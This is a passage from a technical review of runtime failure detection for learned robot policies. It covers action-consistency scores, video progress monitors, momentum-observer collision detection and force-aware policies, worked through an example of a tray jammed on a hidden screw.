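Fang and colleagues raise a broader objection in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They prove that no algorithm can learn to detect OOD data well in every setting, because the training data contain no information about what the foreign data will look like. Suppose an operator's sleeve appears in a few of the tray demonstrations. In one kitchen, most foreign images also contain a sleeve, so a detector that flags sleeves would be useful. In another, foreign images never contain a sleeve, so the same detector would only give false alarms. The demonstrations are identical in both kitchens, so no method that learns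 from them alone can choose the right rule for both.

The same paper identifies conditions under which detection is learnable, so the result does not rule out useful detectors. Engineers can narrow the problem by deciding which disturbances they expect and collecting examples. Photographs of towels and tablecloths would help with those objects, but photographs of the screw from 1.5 m away would help much less because they look almost the same as photographs of a clean runner. This kind of overlap is one of the situations in which Fang and colleagues prove that learning can fail.

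Li and colleagues also object to using distances between features to detect unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate those two classes, and it may give an aeroplane features similar to those of a cat. Distance between features therefore does not measure whether an input came from the training distribution.

For a robot, this is partly an advantage. If the features ignore the colour of a tablecloth, a score based on them will not flag a new one, and the policy probably doesn't need to react to it either. But the same training can also remove information about the screw from the features. Fitting a detector to past failures ties its score more closely to whether the task is failing, though the features may still not contain the cause. Some detectors, such as FIPER and VLA-FAIL, therefore combine a score for the input with one for the policy's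 actions.

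## Detecting erratic actions and missing progress

A policy's actions can reveal a failure even when every camera image looks familiar. An arm may start round the left side of a cup, switch to the right half a second later, and knock the cup over. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) calls this an erratic failure and contrasts it with a task progression failure, in which the policy acts smoothly and consistently but doesn't complete the task. The robot may stall, drift away from its work, or put an object in the wrong place.

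The tray jamming on the screw is usually a task progression failure, because the policy keeps computing the same push. It becomes an erratic failure if the policy starts switching between pushing and pulling back.

Action scores measure how consistent or certain the policy's plans are, so they are well suited to detecting erratic failures. Progress monitors check whether the task is advancing.

### Comparing overlapping plans

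Suppose a policy predicts 16 actions and the robot executes 8 of them before the policy runs again. The first 8 actions in the new prediction cover the same timesteps as the 8 unexecuted actions, so the policy has planned those timesteps twice. STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency) measures how much the two plans differ. It is the action score in Sentinel, a monitor built by Agia and colleagues.

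Comparing a single old plan with a single new one could mislead, because many policies choose at random between several good options. STAC therefore draws a batch of sample plans each time and compares the batches. One of its measures is the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\hat D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\beta}\right).$$

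Here $a$ and $a'$ are samples from the old batch and $b$ and $b'$ are samples from the new one, all trimmed to the period where the two batches overlap. The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones, and $\beta$ sets how quickly $k$ falls as plans differ more.

If every sample in both batches passes the cup on the left, the score is $1+1-2=0$. If all the old samples pass on the left and all the new ones on the right, it is $1+1-0=2$. A policy that stays evenly split between left and right also scores 0, because $0.5+0.5-2\times0.5=0$. When that policy settles on the left, the score rises to $0.5+1-2\times0.5=0.5$, although nothing has gone wrong.

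Sentinel adds up these scores over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a level that about 95% of past successful runs stayed below. Because the scores accumulate, Sentinel can detect slight jitter that lasts a long time.

Agia and colleagues justify the method by comparing a chunk to a forecast. The later actions in a chunk suit the state that the robot should have reached by then. If the robot ends up in a different state, the policy often has to change its plan, so the new plan differs from the old one. The screw also makes the forecast wrong, because the tray has not moved as expected. But the policy has learned to push at both the tray's expected position and its actual one, so the plan may not change.

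### Measuring spread within one batch

FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, looks at how widely the sampled plans spread at a single moment. The policy draws $B$ chunks for the current observation. For each future step, the software sorts the sampled values of each action dimension into bins and computes an entropy from the share of samples in each bin. In one dimension with shares $p_b$, the entropy is

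$$\hat E = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b.$$

FIPER sums the entropies of all the steps in a chunk to get the action-chunk entropy. It then sums the most recent scores in a sliding window, so that one uncertain moment does not trigger an alarm.

Entropy has an advantage over variance when a task has several good solutions. If half of 32 samples pass the cup on the left and half on the right, they fill two bins and the entropy is about 0.69, however far apart the two routes are. If the samples spread evenly over 16 bins, the entropy is 2.77. Variance could be higher in the first case, because the two routes can lie far apart while samples spread over 16 bins can stay close together.

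The calculation treats each future step separately, since estimating the entropy of whole chunks would take far too many samples. This loses some information, because samples that agree at each step considered alone could still form quite different movements.

### A score that needs only one plan

Agia and colleagues report that STAC adds negligible computation for diffusion policies, whose samples a graphics processor can draw in parallel. The added computation matters more for a VLA with billions of parameters. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) found that STAC and FIPER's entropy score, with 32 samples each, were too slow to run live with the VLAs they tested.

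Their alternative, action chunk consistency (ACC), uses only the chunks that the policy computes anyway. If a chunk has $H$ actions and the robot executes $R$ of them, the score is

$$\hat s_t = \frac{1}{D(H-R)} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{1}{v_d} \sum_{i=1}^{H-R} \left| a^{\,t-1}_{R+i,\,d} - a^{\,t}_{i,\,d} \right|.$$

In practice the actions are the planned positions of the gripper, so $D=3$. The inner sum measures how much the old and new plans differ over the time steps they share. The divisor $v_d$ is the distance that the overlapping part of the new plan covers in direction $d$, so a 5 mm difference counts for more in a slow insertion than in a fast reach. A minimum value for $v_d$ keeps the score from becoming enormous when the robot is nearly stationary.

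Robots also change plans during successful runs, so Seligmann and colleagues smooth the score by adding 90% of its previous value to 10% of the new measurement. The complete VLA-FAIL detector adds a second score, a Mahalanobis distance on the policy's features. The two scores together add only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each computation.

### A steady push against the screw

Suppose the tray has jammed against the screw 200 mm into the rack, and full insertion is at 400 mm. The policy outputs chunks of four target positions, and the arm executes two before the policy runs again. In the demonstrations, the target position was always the end of the rack, and the low-level controller moved the arm there with limited speed and force. Given a view of the tray halfway in, the policy therefore outputs (400, 400, 400, 400). The arm presses the tray against the screw for two steps, the view stays the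 same, and the policy outputs the same four numbers again.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | All old and new samples agree: 1 + 1 − 2 | 0 |
| FIPER's entropy | All samples fall in one bin: −1 × log 1 | 0 |
| VLA-FAIL's ACC | Old and new targets match: 400 − 400 | 0 |

Noise in real plans would raise the scores slightly, but they could still be lower than in a successful run, where the policy has to choose a grasp or correct its aim.

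The result changes if the commands are recorded differently. Suppose the demonstrations contain closely spaced targets, so that the policy outputs (205, 210, 215, 220) from the halfway view. On a clear runner, the tray reaches 210 mm and the next chunk begins with 215 and 220, matching the old chunk. On the blocked runner, the tray stays at 200 mm and the next chunk is again (205, 210, 215, 220). The old chunk's 215 and 220 now cover the same time steps as the new chunk's 205 and 210, so the two chunks differ by 10 mm at each of those steps.

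If the minimum for $v_d$ is 10 mm and the other two directions agree, ACC is $10/10/3 \approx 0.33$ at every new plan. The smoothed score passes half that value after seven plans, which may trigger an alarm. STAC would also rise if it compares target positions. But if the policy's actions are relative movements, such as "5 mm forward" four times in a row, STAC compares 5 with 5 and stays at 0. FIPER's entropy is 0 in all these versions because the samples always agree.

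Whether a consistency score detects the jam can therefore depend on whether the engineers expressed the commands as relative movements or absolute positions. Converting relative movements to absolute positions is an easy precaution, but it does not help when the target is fixed. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which both the features and the actions stay consistent, such as when a policy confidently stops.

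### Running totals and time limits

Sentinel's running total would eventually raise an alarm even in the fixed-target example, if noise kept the individual scores slightly above 0. Suppose a normal run has 100 plans and a total of 2.0, and the threshold is 2.5. The tray jams after 50 plans with a total of 1.0, and each later plan adds 0.01. The alarm comes 150 plans later, or 75 seconds at two plans a second, because the run has lasted so long and not because the policy's behaviour has changed.

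The FIPER experiments showed the same effect in real data. Accumulating scores over the whole run could increase accuracy, but it detected failures very late, mostly because failed runs lasted longer than successful ones. A sliding window raised alarms much earlier.

This may help explain why two papers report different accuracies for STAC. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the Sentinel work, reports a balanced accuracy above 90% on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. In FIPER's comparison, which used test data from the same task, STAC scored 71%. FIPER averaged results over ten threshold settings and chose window lengths using a measure that rewards early alarms, whereas Sentinel used the running total.

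A clock measures the length of a run more directly. If the demonstrations last 8 to 12 seconds and the limit is 15 seconds, a tray that jams after 5 seconds triggers an alarm 10 seconds later. Separate limits for each stage can shorten the wait. If the tray never takes more than 3 seconds to go from halfway to fully inserted, a 4-second limit for that stage would be enough, but the software must detect when the stage begins. Under a related rule, the software reports the robot as stuck when its arm stops moving.

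Time limits work less well for tasks whose length varies a lot. They also fail when the robot wrongly finishes early, for example by releasing the jammed tray and returning to its starting position. Seligmann and colleagues use the time limit as a baseline when they score detectors. They count a missed failure as detected at the end of the run, so a detector gets credit only for how much earlier it detects the failure.

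### Judging progress from video

Sentinel's progress monitor is a vision-language model. Its prompt contains a description of the task, images of the robot from the start of the run up to the present, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model generates its reasoning as text, then outputs "ok" or "failure". The prompt includes the times because a slow robot and a stuck one can look alike.

A single image is not enough to detect missing progress. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, GPT-4o raised an alarm on every run, including the successful ones, when it received one image at a time. With video, its false-positive rate fell to 9%.

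The model can detect a jam even if the screw is not visible in the video. With the camera described earlier, a tray stuck 200 mm short of the end is about 60 pixels from where it should be, and a model that compares images over several seconds has a good chance of detecting that the tray has stopped. But if the screw were 5 mm from the end of the runner, the tray would stop only about 1.5 pixels short and could look fully inserted.

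Agia's results depend strongly on the type of failure. The table covers runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, where most failures involved erratic actions, and runs in which a real robot pushed a chair. Times are measured from the start of each run.

| Task | Detector | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Mean time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated) | STAC | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
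| Closing a box (simulated) | GPT-4o on video | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| Closing a box (simulated) | Sentinel (both) | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |
| Pushing a chair (real) | STAC | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Pushing a chair (real) | GPT-4o on video | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Pushing a chair (real) | Sentinel (both) | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

The box results also show what STAC adds to the novelty scores of the previous section. A detector that compared the policy's features with those of past successes raised an alarm on every run with an unfamiliar box, including those in which the policy closed it. The video monitor added little to STAC on this task. It helped catch the last 1% of failures but raised the false-positive rate from 7% to 10%.

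The video monitor was much more useful in a second set of simulated tests, where the unfamiliar conditions mainly caused task progression failures. STAC alone detected 44% of these failures, while Sentinel detected 93%, with a 7% increase in the false-positive rate. Some of STAC's detections may have come from its running total rather than from inconsistent actions. The chair results are less precise because they come from ten failed and ten successful runs, so each run changes a rate by 10 percentage points.

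None of these tests placed an obstruction in the robot's way. Agia varied the size and proportions of the box and the T-shaped block, and the starting positions of the chair and an object that the robots had to cover. The 93% therefore applies to policies that stalled or went astray because an object's size or position was unfamiliar. A jammed tray may look similar on video, but these tests did not measure whether it does.

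Speed is the other limitation. GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to answer, and Agia and colleagues accept the delay because they consider progression failures less urgent than erratic ones. This is reasonable for a robot that has put a cup on the wrong shelf, but much less so for a jammed arm. In the earlier example where the commanded position keeps moving ahead of the tray, the force reached 50 newtons after ten commands, which takes half a second at 20 commands a second. A video monitor with a delay of several seconds can report such a jam, but something faster has to limit the force.

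The response times and error rates come from tests in 2024, and newer models may well be faster and more accurate. A faster model would still need to watch the tray long enough to tell a jam from a pause.

### Estimating progress and predicting outcomes

A learned progress model uses images and the task description to estimate how close the task is to completion, for instance on a scale from 0 to 1. Software can then raise an alarm if the estimate stops rising. For the jammed tray, the estimate might stay near 0.5.

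Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding models of this kind to VLA-FAIL to cover failures with consistent actions, but they did not test the combination. Agia and colleagues cite earlier work in which a vision-language model gave reliable estimates only after extra training on the task. They also cite a system that used about 100,000 labelled runs to judge whether whole runs had succeeded. Sentinel's video monitor needed no such training.

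Another approach is to predict the robot's next sensor readings and compare them with the actual ones. This can detect the jam in the fixed-target example without modelling the screw. A model trained on clear runners predicts that the gripper will move forward by several millimetres after each command. The joint sensors show no movement, so the error is large even though the policy's plans agree perfectly.

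Seligmann and colleagues tested RAPT, a method of this type designed for walking humanoids. They trained it on the gripper's position, whether the gripper was open or closed, and the previous commands. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that fall on failing runs and a perfect score is 1. RAPT averaged 0.85 with one VLA and 0.71 with another, compared with 0.94 and 0.77 for VLA-FAIL.

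RAPT was weaker overall, but on one of the drawer tasks with the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.68 for VLA-FAIL, and detected failures earlier. The averages include many kinds of failure, so they don't show which method would better detect a blocked arm. RAPT's model has a memory, and after some time without movement it might start to predict that the gripper will stay still. The first few prediction errors after contact could then be the most informative.

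Predicting whole camera images is harder, and Seligmann and colleagues consider it computationally demanding and noisy. It could also add little when an obstruction stops the arm, because the joint sensors already record that the arm has stopped.

### Requiring both signals or accepting either

Most of these monitors combine two signals. Sentinel stops the robot if either STAC or the video model raises an alarm, and VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either ACC or its feature distance indicates a failure. FIPER raises an alarm only when its action entropy and its novelty score, a version of random network distillation, are high at the same time.

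To avoid false alarms on harmless novelty, FIPER raises an alarm only when the novelty score and the policy's uncertainty are both high. A new tablecloth raises the novelty score but may not make the policy uncertain. A choice between two grasps can make the policy briefly uncertain even in a familiar scene. Requiring both signals rules out many of these cases.

The FIPER tests covered three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing the T-shaped block) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). FIPER's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.66 for sorting to 0.96 for the chair and averaged 0.78, compared with 0.68 for STAC. When FIPER correctly detected a failure, it raised the alarm an average of 30% of the way through the maximum run length.

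The 0.78 is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the window length and the type of threshold that performed best across the same five environments. The unfamiliar conditions changed the shape, size or position of blocks, targets, the rope or the chair, and none included a hidden obstruction.

The choice between "both" and "either" made a large difference, as did the type of threshold. A constant threshold stays the same throughout a run. A time-varying threshold changes during the run based on the scores of past successes, treating each moment separately. A band also changes based on those scores, but it accounts for the whole course of a run.

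| Threshold | Both signals: true positives | Both signals: false positives | Either signal: true positives | Either signal: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying | 91% | 35% | 100% | 95% |
| Band | 72% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 93% | 57% |

With the time-varying threshold, FIPER caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs when it required both signals. When either signal was enough, it caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs. The time-varying threshold gave FIPER its best overall score for accuracy and speed, but FIPER's bound on false alarms does not apply to it.

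These figures also give a sense of each signal's separate false-positive rate. If the windows were the same in both tests, the two rates must add up to at least $35\% + 95\% = 130\%$, because a run with both alarms counts towards each rate. Used alone, the signals would have raised false alarms on an average of at least 65% of successful runs, so it makes sense to require both.

VLA-FAIL starts from two less sensitive scores, each with a constant threshold. Each score usually raised few false alarms but missed many failures. One score, ACC, worked well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements, while the other, the feature distance, tended to do better when the policy kept retrying an action or fell back on movements that didn't suit the scene.

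Raising an alarm when either signal fires can catch more failures while adding few false alarms. When $\pi_{0.5}$ stacked T-shaped blocks, ACC caught 35% of the failures and the feature distance caught 53%. Together they caught 66%, with no false alarms. Combining them added more false alarms on the drawer task, where ACC caught 50% of failures with a 25% false-positive rate and the feature distance caught 61% with a 12% rate. Together they caught 69% with a 33% rate.

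The real-world tests covered six tasks and two VLAs, $\pi_{0.5}$ and the smaller X-VLA, with about 80 runs for each pairing of task and model. VLA-FAIL's true-positive rate ranged from 33% to 100%, and its false-positive rate from 0 to 33%. Some of these rates are imprecise. After Seligmann and colleagues set aside 20 successful runs to choose the thresholds, only about 2% of X-VLA's remaining runs on the stacking task succeeded, so the absence of false alarms there is very weak evidence of a low false-positive rate.

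The best method also varied with the task and the VLA. VLA-FAIL caught its smallest share of failures, 33%, when $\pi_{0.5}$ performed a task with a mixer, while FIPER's entropy score alone caught 77% of the same failures. With X-VLA, STAC caught every failure on a task with cups and none on the other five tasks. An engineer would have to test a detector with the actual policy and task before relying on it.

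Seligmann and colleagues chose the six tasks to cover high precision, several valid solutions, long sequences and dependence on instructions. None of these criteria involves a blocked arm. Their simulated tests used LIBERO-Plus, whose seven disturbances also do not include hidden obstructions.

Requiring both signals can make FIPER miss an obstruction. Even if engineers added joint torque to its novelty score and the score rose sharply when the tray hit the screw, FIPER would raise no alarm as long as the policy kept pushing with low entropy. Under VLA-FAIL's rule, the same torque reading could stop the arm even if the policy showed no uncertainty.

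## Detecting unexpected contact through force, torque and touch

The tray robot's camera barely registers a 3 mm screw head at 1.5 m, but the arm's motors register the contact as soon as the tray hits it. The obstruction's height makes little difference to the motors' reading, because a 3 mm screw head and a 30 mm bolt both stop the tray, and the arm pushes against either with the same force, such as the steady 5 newtons in the earlier example.

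Robots can measure such a force in several places. Some arms have torque sensors in their joints, and others estimate torque from motor current. A six-axis sensor at the wrist measures three forces and three torques, and a touch-sensitive skin can locate the contact. These methods can't prevent the first touch, only limit what happens afterwards.

### The stages of a collision

*Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017), a survey of methods for arms that work near people, divides the handling of a collision into seven phases. The robot first tries to avoid the collision or soften it. It then determines whether a collision has occurred (detection), which part of the robot is involved and, if possible, the point of contact (isolation), and the size and direction of the force (identification). Next it interprets the event, for instance as accidental or intentional, light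 or severe (classification). It might react by stopping, slowing down, pulling back or reducing its stiffness, and finally it resumes the task or abandons it.

Detection, isolation and identification require only a physical model of the robot. The later phases also depend on the task. At the screw, a monitor could measure a 5-newton force against the gripper without any information about racks, but it would need that information to tell an obstruction from the end of the runner.

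### How the momentum observer works

Consider one joint with moment of inertia $I$, turning at speed $\dot q$. Its momentum is $p = I\dot q$, and the total torque on the joint determines how fast that momentum changes. Leaving out friction for now,

$$\dot p = \tau_m - g(q) + \tau_{\text{ext}}.$$

The software can calculate the motor torque $\tau_m$ from the motor current, and it can calculate the gravity torque $g(q)$ from a model of the arm. The external torque $\tau_{\text{ext}}$, which comes from contact, is unknown.

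Solving the equation for $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ requires the joint's acceleration. Most robots measure only position, and differentiating position twice amplifies the sensor noise. The momentum observer avoids this step by computing a predicted momentum $\hat p$ alongside the measured one. The prediction uses an estimate $r$ in place of the unknown torque:

$$\dot{\hat p} = \tau_m - g(q) + r, \qquad r = K(p - \hat p).$$

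Both momenta start out equal, so $r$ starts at zero. When something pushes on the arm, the measured momentum departs from the prediction and $r$ changes. Differentiating the second equation and substituting the other two gives

$$\dot r = K(\dot p - \dot{\hat p}) = K(\tau_{\text{ext}} - r).$$

The motor and gravity torques have cancelled. The residual $r$ moves towards the external torque at a rate set by the gain $K$, which makes it a first-order filter of that torque. If contact starts at time 0 and the torque then stays constant,

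$$r(t) = \tau_{\text{ext}}\,(1 - e^{-Kt}).$$

A whole arm has momentum $p = M(q)\dot q$, where $M(q)$ is its inertia matrix, and the model needs an extra term for the forces that moving joints exert on one another. The final equation still holds for each joint, with that joint's own residual and external torque.

Suppose the screw pushes back with 5 newtons along a line 0.8 m from a joint's axis. The external torque is $5 \times 0.8 = 4$ newton-metres (Nm). With a gain of 50 per second and an alarm threshold of 2 Nm, the residual has to reach half its final value, which takes

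$$t = \frac{1}{50}\ln\frac{4}{4-2} \approx 0.014\ \text{s}.$$

The same formula gives the delay for other settings.

| Threshold | Gain 25 per second | Gain 50 per second | Gain 75 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Nm | 12 ms | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| 2 Nm | 28 ms | 14 ms | 9 ms |
| 3 Nm | 55 ms | 28 ms | 18 ms |
| 4 Nm or more | never | never | never |

A higher gain shortens the delay but lets through more sensor noise. In a simulated impact between an arm and a human head, Haddadin and colleagues found that almost immediate detection would need a gain of at least 500 per second. On the real arm, noise, model errors and communication delays limited the gain to between 25 and 75 per second. When that arm hit a crash-test dummy's head at 2 m/s, the alarm came about 5 ms after contact, halfway through the 10 ms impact. A jammed tray is easier to detect because the force persists.

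A simpler method, the energy observer, tracks the power that the contact transfers to the arm. Power is torque times speed, so the signal disappears when the arm stops. In one experiment, someone pushed a stationary arm with gradually increasing force and the energy observer did not respond. A tray that stops suddenly against the screw would produce at most a brief signal. The momentum observer also works at zero speed, so its residual stays high for as long as the arm pushes.

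### Finding the point of contact

A force on one link of an arm can produce torque only in the joints between that link and the base. The software can therefore identify the link in contact by finding the joint farthest from the base whose residual exceeds its threshold. Haddadin and colleagues tested this by having a person block the fourth link of a moving arm by hand. The residuals of joints 2 and 4 exceeded their thresholds, and the software correctly selected link 4. Joints 1 and 3 gave no signal because the force had no leverage about their axes. The arm came to rest in about 200 ms.

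The residuals can also locate the contact along the link if there is only one contact and it exerts a force without any twist. The software calculates the line the force acts along and finds where that line meets the robot's surface. Haddadin and colleagues placed a 1 kg mass at six positions on a resting arm, and the estimates were off by 0.4 to 1.2 cm.

If the tray's runners are 30 cm apart, that accuracy would be more than enough to tell which one has the screw. But the tray also rubs against both runners, and body sensing alone cannot separate several contact forces. The estimated line of force would fall between the runners, closer to the screw if the screw's force is much larger than the friction.

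### How friction and model errors hide light contact

With perfect sensors and a perfect model, any nonzero residual would mean contact. In practice, the residual also includes sensor noise, errors in the arm's modelled weight and inertia, and joint friction, which varies with load, temperature and time. Haddadin and colleagues set the threshold by moving the arm without contact for long enough, recording the largest residual for each joint and adding a small margin. They acknowledge that this threshold can miss light contacts and detect soft ones late.

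In their experiment with the blocked arm, they set each threshold to 5% of the joint's maximum torque, which is 9 Nm for the two joints nearest the base, 4 Nm for the next two and 1.75 Nm for the last three. They describe these thresholds as rather sensitive and report no false alarms anywhere in the arm's workspace. However, a 4 Nm torque on either of the first two joints would not raise an alarm, and a force applied 0.8 m from either joint would have to exceed 11 N to do so.

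A joint closer to the gripper may have a lower threshold, but a push usually has less leverage on it. At a distance of 0.2 m and a threshold of 1.75 Nm, a push must reach almost 9 newtons to be detected, so the steady 5-newton push could go unnoticed there too.

The observer does better if the commanded position keeps moving ahead of the jammed tray. In the earlier example, the force grew by 100 newtons per second and reached 50 newtons after half a second. The torque on the joint 0.8 m away therefore grows by 80 Nm per second. With a gain of 50, the residual lags the torque by 20 ms, so it passes 9 Nm after about 0.13 seconds, when the force is about 13 newtons.

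An object in the gripper can also cause false alarms. A 0.5 kg tray held 0.8 m out from a horizontal joint axis adds 3.9 Nm of gravity torque. If the model leaves out the tray, the residual rises by almost as much as it would from the jam, and a detector with a 2 Nm threshold would raise an alarm whenever the arm picks up a tray. Engineers can add the tray's weight to the model or have the robot measure it after each grasp.

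Torque sensors on the output side of the gearbox remove most of the motor friction from the measurement. A cheaper option is a high-pass filter, which discards slow changes in the residual, including many of the model's errors. Haddadin and colleagues recommend it for detecting fast, stiff impacts, but it works less well when force builds up slowly. With a gain of 50 per second, a torque that rises by 80 Nm per second produces a filtered signal of only $80/50 = 1.6$ Nm. That stays below a 2 Nm threshold however hard the arm eventually pushes, so it is safer to use the filtered signal alongside the ordinary residual than to replace the residual with it.

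### When contact is part of the task

An arm moving freely should touch nothing, so any contact is suspicious, but an arm sliding a tray is in contact from beginning to end. Suppose friction on a clean runner takes 2 newtons to overcome, and the arm presses the tray against the stop at the end of the rack with 5 newtons. With a lever arm of 0.8 m, these forces produce torques of 1.6 Nm and 4 Nm. A threshold of 2 Nm detects the screw but also raises an alarm at the end of every successful insertion, while a threshold above 4 Nm misses both the screw and the stop.

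The screw stops the tray at 200 mm and the rack stops it at 400 mm, so a monitor can distinguish the two events by comparing the measured force with the forces that successful insertions produced at the same position. This could work even for a screw 5 mm before the end, where the camera image would differ by only 1.5 pixels. Joint encoders can usually measure a 5 mm difference easily, although the tray might slip in the gripper by about as much.

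Some industrial robots already use a version of this idea, which Haddadin and colleagues call a torque tube. The software records the motor torques along a fixed movement, adds a margin on each side, and raises an alarm if the torques in a later run leave that range. The recorded torques include friction, so nobody has to model it. But they apply to one movement at one speed, and a learned policy computes a new movement each time. Indexing the forces by the tray's position instead of by time removes part of the problem, though speed and grip still affect the forces.

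Tight insertion is harder because normal and abnormal forces can occur at the same position. A plug may touch the rim of its socket before it slides in, so a monitor that reacts to the first touch would stop many good attempts. In the tests with misaligned plugs described earlier, the force rose and then stayed high. How long the force lasts and whether the plug is still moving may therefore be more informative than a single force reading.

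### Policies that receive force readings

A policy can also take force readings as input, so that it can respond to contact without a separate monitor. *ForceVLA* (2025) adds readings from a six-axis sensor to the inputs of the VLA $\pi_0$. A small network converts the readings into tokens, the units of data that such models process. A mixture of experts, a group of subnetworks that each handle part of the input, combines these tokens with the image and instruction features. The combined features guide the calculation that turns random noise into an action chunk.

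Such policies can be too slow to respond to contact. $\pi_0$ takes 73 ms to compute a chunk, about five times as long as the momentum observer takes to detect the screw in the worked example. *FAVLA* (2026) therefore divides the work between two networks. A large vision-language model processes the images, the instruction and past forces, and predicts how much the contact force will soon change. A smaller network computes the actions from current force measurements and runs more often when the predicted change is large. On five precise, contact-heavy tasks with real robots, the system succeeded in 88.8% of attempts on average, compared with 69.6% for the best alternative. It also reduced peak contact forces.

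In the case of the screw, the lower peak forces matter more than the success rate because they limit the damage from an unexpected jam. High success on practised tasks is weaker evidence of how the policy would handle a jam, because demonstrations without jams don't show it what to do when the tray stops, even if they include force readings.

*FR-VLA* (2026) varies how strongly force influences the policy. Its model estimates from the images and the instruction how relevant force is to the current action, and strengthens or weakens the force signal accordingly. It had the highest average success rate across six stages of five real-world tasks on two types of robot, and the strength of the force signal changed with the phase of contact.

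That design suits contact that the images help to predict, such as a plug approaching a socket, but it could handle unmodelled obstructions less well. The image shows a tray halfway along a clear runner, so the model may give force little weight just when the screw has stopped the tray. *FR-VLA*'s published results do not show whether this happens. A separate monitor that reads the torque directly would be a sensible precaution, because its alarm does not depend on the image.

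### Legged robots that free a trapped foot

The best evidence that a learned policy can handle obstacles it cannot see comes from walking robots. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal that uses no camera or lidar. It receives a history of readings from the joints and an inertial sensor in the body.

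The walking policy was trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, in two stages. A teacher policy first learned to walk with full information about the terrain and its foot contacts. A student policy then learned to match the teacher using only the sensor readings that the real robot has. The simulated terrain became harder as the policy improved.

When one of the real robot's front feet caught on a step 16.8 cm high, the policy lifted the foot over it, a reflex nobody had programmed. The front feet normally rise no more than 12.9 and 13.6 cm on flat ground, but after catching they rose as high as 22.5 and 18.5 cm. The policy also reacted when an obstacle hit the middle of the shin, which a contact sensor in the foot would miss.

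The simulator contained only rigid ground, yet the robot walked through mud, snow and thick vegetation. In an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the policy controlled two robots over four one-hour missions without failing.

This is a strong counterexample to the idea that a policy must keep pushing against something it has not seen. Unlike the tray policy, Lee and colleagues' policy had a record of recent body movements and had trained on steps that presumably trapped its feet many times. Its problem was also easier, because lifting a foot higher works against most low obstacles, whereas no single movement gets a tray past every kind of obstruction.

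A robot with cameras must also decide what to do when they disagree with its legs. Deep snow, for example, can look like solid ground. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) handles this with a learned gate. A network with memory combines the body readings, the features $l_t^e$ from outside sensors and its own earlier state into a preliminary summary $b'_t$. It then computes

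$$\alpha = \sigma(g_a(b'_t)), \qquad b_t = \alpha \odot l_t^e + g_b(b'_t).$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps each entry of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $g_a$ and $g_b$ are two small networks, and $\odot$ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry. When an entry of $\alpha$ is near 0, the corresponding outside measurement has almost no direct effect on the final summary $b_t$. When it is near 1, the measurement passes through almost unchanged. Because body readings help determine $\alpha$, a foot that sinks through apparent ground can reduce the influence of the terrain measurements. In *FR-VLA*, by contrast, the images control the influence of force. *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (van Marum, Sabatelli and Kasaei, 2023) adapted this kind of gate to two-legged walking.

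Contact can also correct a robot's map. *Coupling Vision and Proprioception for Navigation of Legged Robots* (2021) describes a system that uses body readings to estimate how likely it is that the robot is in a collision or about to fall. The system then updates the map and adjusts the walking speed, so the planner can route the robot around something the camera missed. *Quadruped robot traversing 3D complex environments with limited perception* (2024) extends collision detection to each limb, using only body sensing.

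### Vines, ropes and nets

Thin, flexible obstacles are harder to detect than steps because the force builds up gradually. Yim, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Proprioception and reaction for walking among entanglements*, adapted the momentum observer to the four-legged robot Spirit 40. A leg carries about half the robot's weight while its foot is on the ground, which produces a large residual that takes time to fade after the foot lifts. That residual could hide the much smaller pull of a vine, so they reset the observer during the first 30 ms of each swing.

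The detector uses a gain of 25 per second and a threshold of 2 Nm. It counts only torques that hold the leg back, since an obstacle behind the leg does not block its way. When the torque on a leg passes the threshold, the leg folds upwards while pressing lightly forwards, so that the obstacle slides off the bottom of the leg. If the detector registers contact too late in a swing, the leg starts folding at the beginning of the next swing.

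The robot's standard gait failed in all three trials with elastic cords. The new method, which folds the legs only after contact, succeeded in all three, as did folding them on every step. Folding on every step used 170 watts in open terrain, compared with 87 for the new method, but it was faster among the cords, at 0.42 m/s compared with 0.17.

In further tests with soft cords, ropes, a rigid bar, a mixture of these, and a football net, the robot succeeded in 14 of 16 trials. Both failures were in the net, which it crossed in two of four attempts. A wire that broke easily caused only a small torque. Measuring force therefore has an advantage over using a camera, which may show a wire without revealing whether the robot can walk through it.

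Outdoors, the robot advanced 1.65 m through vines in 6.5 seconds before it fell, compared with 0.33 m using the standard controller. Yim and colleagues blame the fall on errors in the camera-based estimate of the body's position. They suggest matching the response to the obstacle by pushing through it, stepping over it, changing the gait or planning another route, but their system implements only stepping over.

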